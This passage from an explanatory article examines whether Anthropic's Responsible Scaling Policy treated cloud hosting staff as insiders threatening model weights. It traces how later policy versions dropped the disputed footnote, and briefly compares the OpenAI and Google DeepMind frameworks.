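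In most of the documented cases of staff misuse in the previous section, people acted on their own and for themselves. A lone administrator is probably a more realistic threat to most customers than a theft planned by the whole company. Such a person is also easier to classify as an insider rather than a corporate espionage team, so the footnote matters more in that case than in Habryka's example.

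Anthropic's policy classified attackers by type and made no exception for those who were unlikely to try, so the low probability of an attack by a hosting company doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise. Anthropic could have written in the policy that it trusted its hosting companies because they had too much to lose. Habryka said he would have considered it reasonable not to defend against major American competitors if the policy had said so clearly.

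### What the later versions changed

Habryka had suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major hosting companies, a different word for the excluded group, or a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for clarification or revision in the next version. He also said the episode had made him more doubtful about putting so much detail in the policy.

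Anthropic (2026) announced the next version, 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July and is still listed as current on the company's policy page, updated on 2 December. It adopts none of Habryka's suggestions. It no longer contains the list of attackers or the insider footnote, and it does not mention hosting companies. Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks.

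This removed the disputed sentence but didn't settle whether cloud staff count as insiders. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The May 2025 report on those protections includes corporate espionage teams in their scope, excludes sophisticated insiders, and refers readers to version 2.2 for the distinction. A reader checking which attackers the current protections cover could therefore end up back at the old footnote.

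The new policy also uses "insider" without defining it. For AI that can automate the work of leading researchers, it recommends that developers guard against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". The word "other" suggests that some insiders are not employees. However, the next paragraph discusses restricting "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, and it is unclear whether a cloud company's technician would count as a contractor.

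Another recommendation at the same level matters for hosting companies that also develop AI. It calls for security against the strongest plausible attackers, but would not require developers to treat one another as threats to their model weights if a credible industry-wide safety regime bound them all. Google might then no longer count as a threat to Anthropic's weights, even while hosting them. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following such advice on its own.

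Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are now meant to detail its actual protections. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the security of model weights. The policy requires these reports to describe security measures and their effectiveness, but not to state which hosting staff the company trusts, and Anthropic can redact details that would help an attacker. In some cases an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. A reviewer could use this process to ask about cloud staff, although reviewing a report does not involve inspecting a data centre.

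### Other developers

OpenAI also runs its models on other companies' servers, so it faces the same question. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes general security controls, such as limiting access and commissioning independent audits. The framework has no list of attackers like Anthropic's old one, and appears not to specify whether a hosting company's administrators count as insiders. This makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise about them, but gives outsiders less to check.

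The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security levels based on RAND's, so they share RAND's focus on employees. This causes fewer problems for Google because it mostly runs its models in data centres it operates itself, where the administrators who can reach the weights are usually its own employees.
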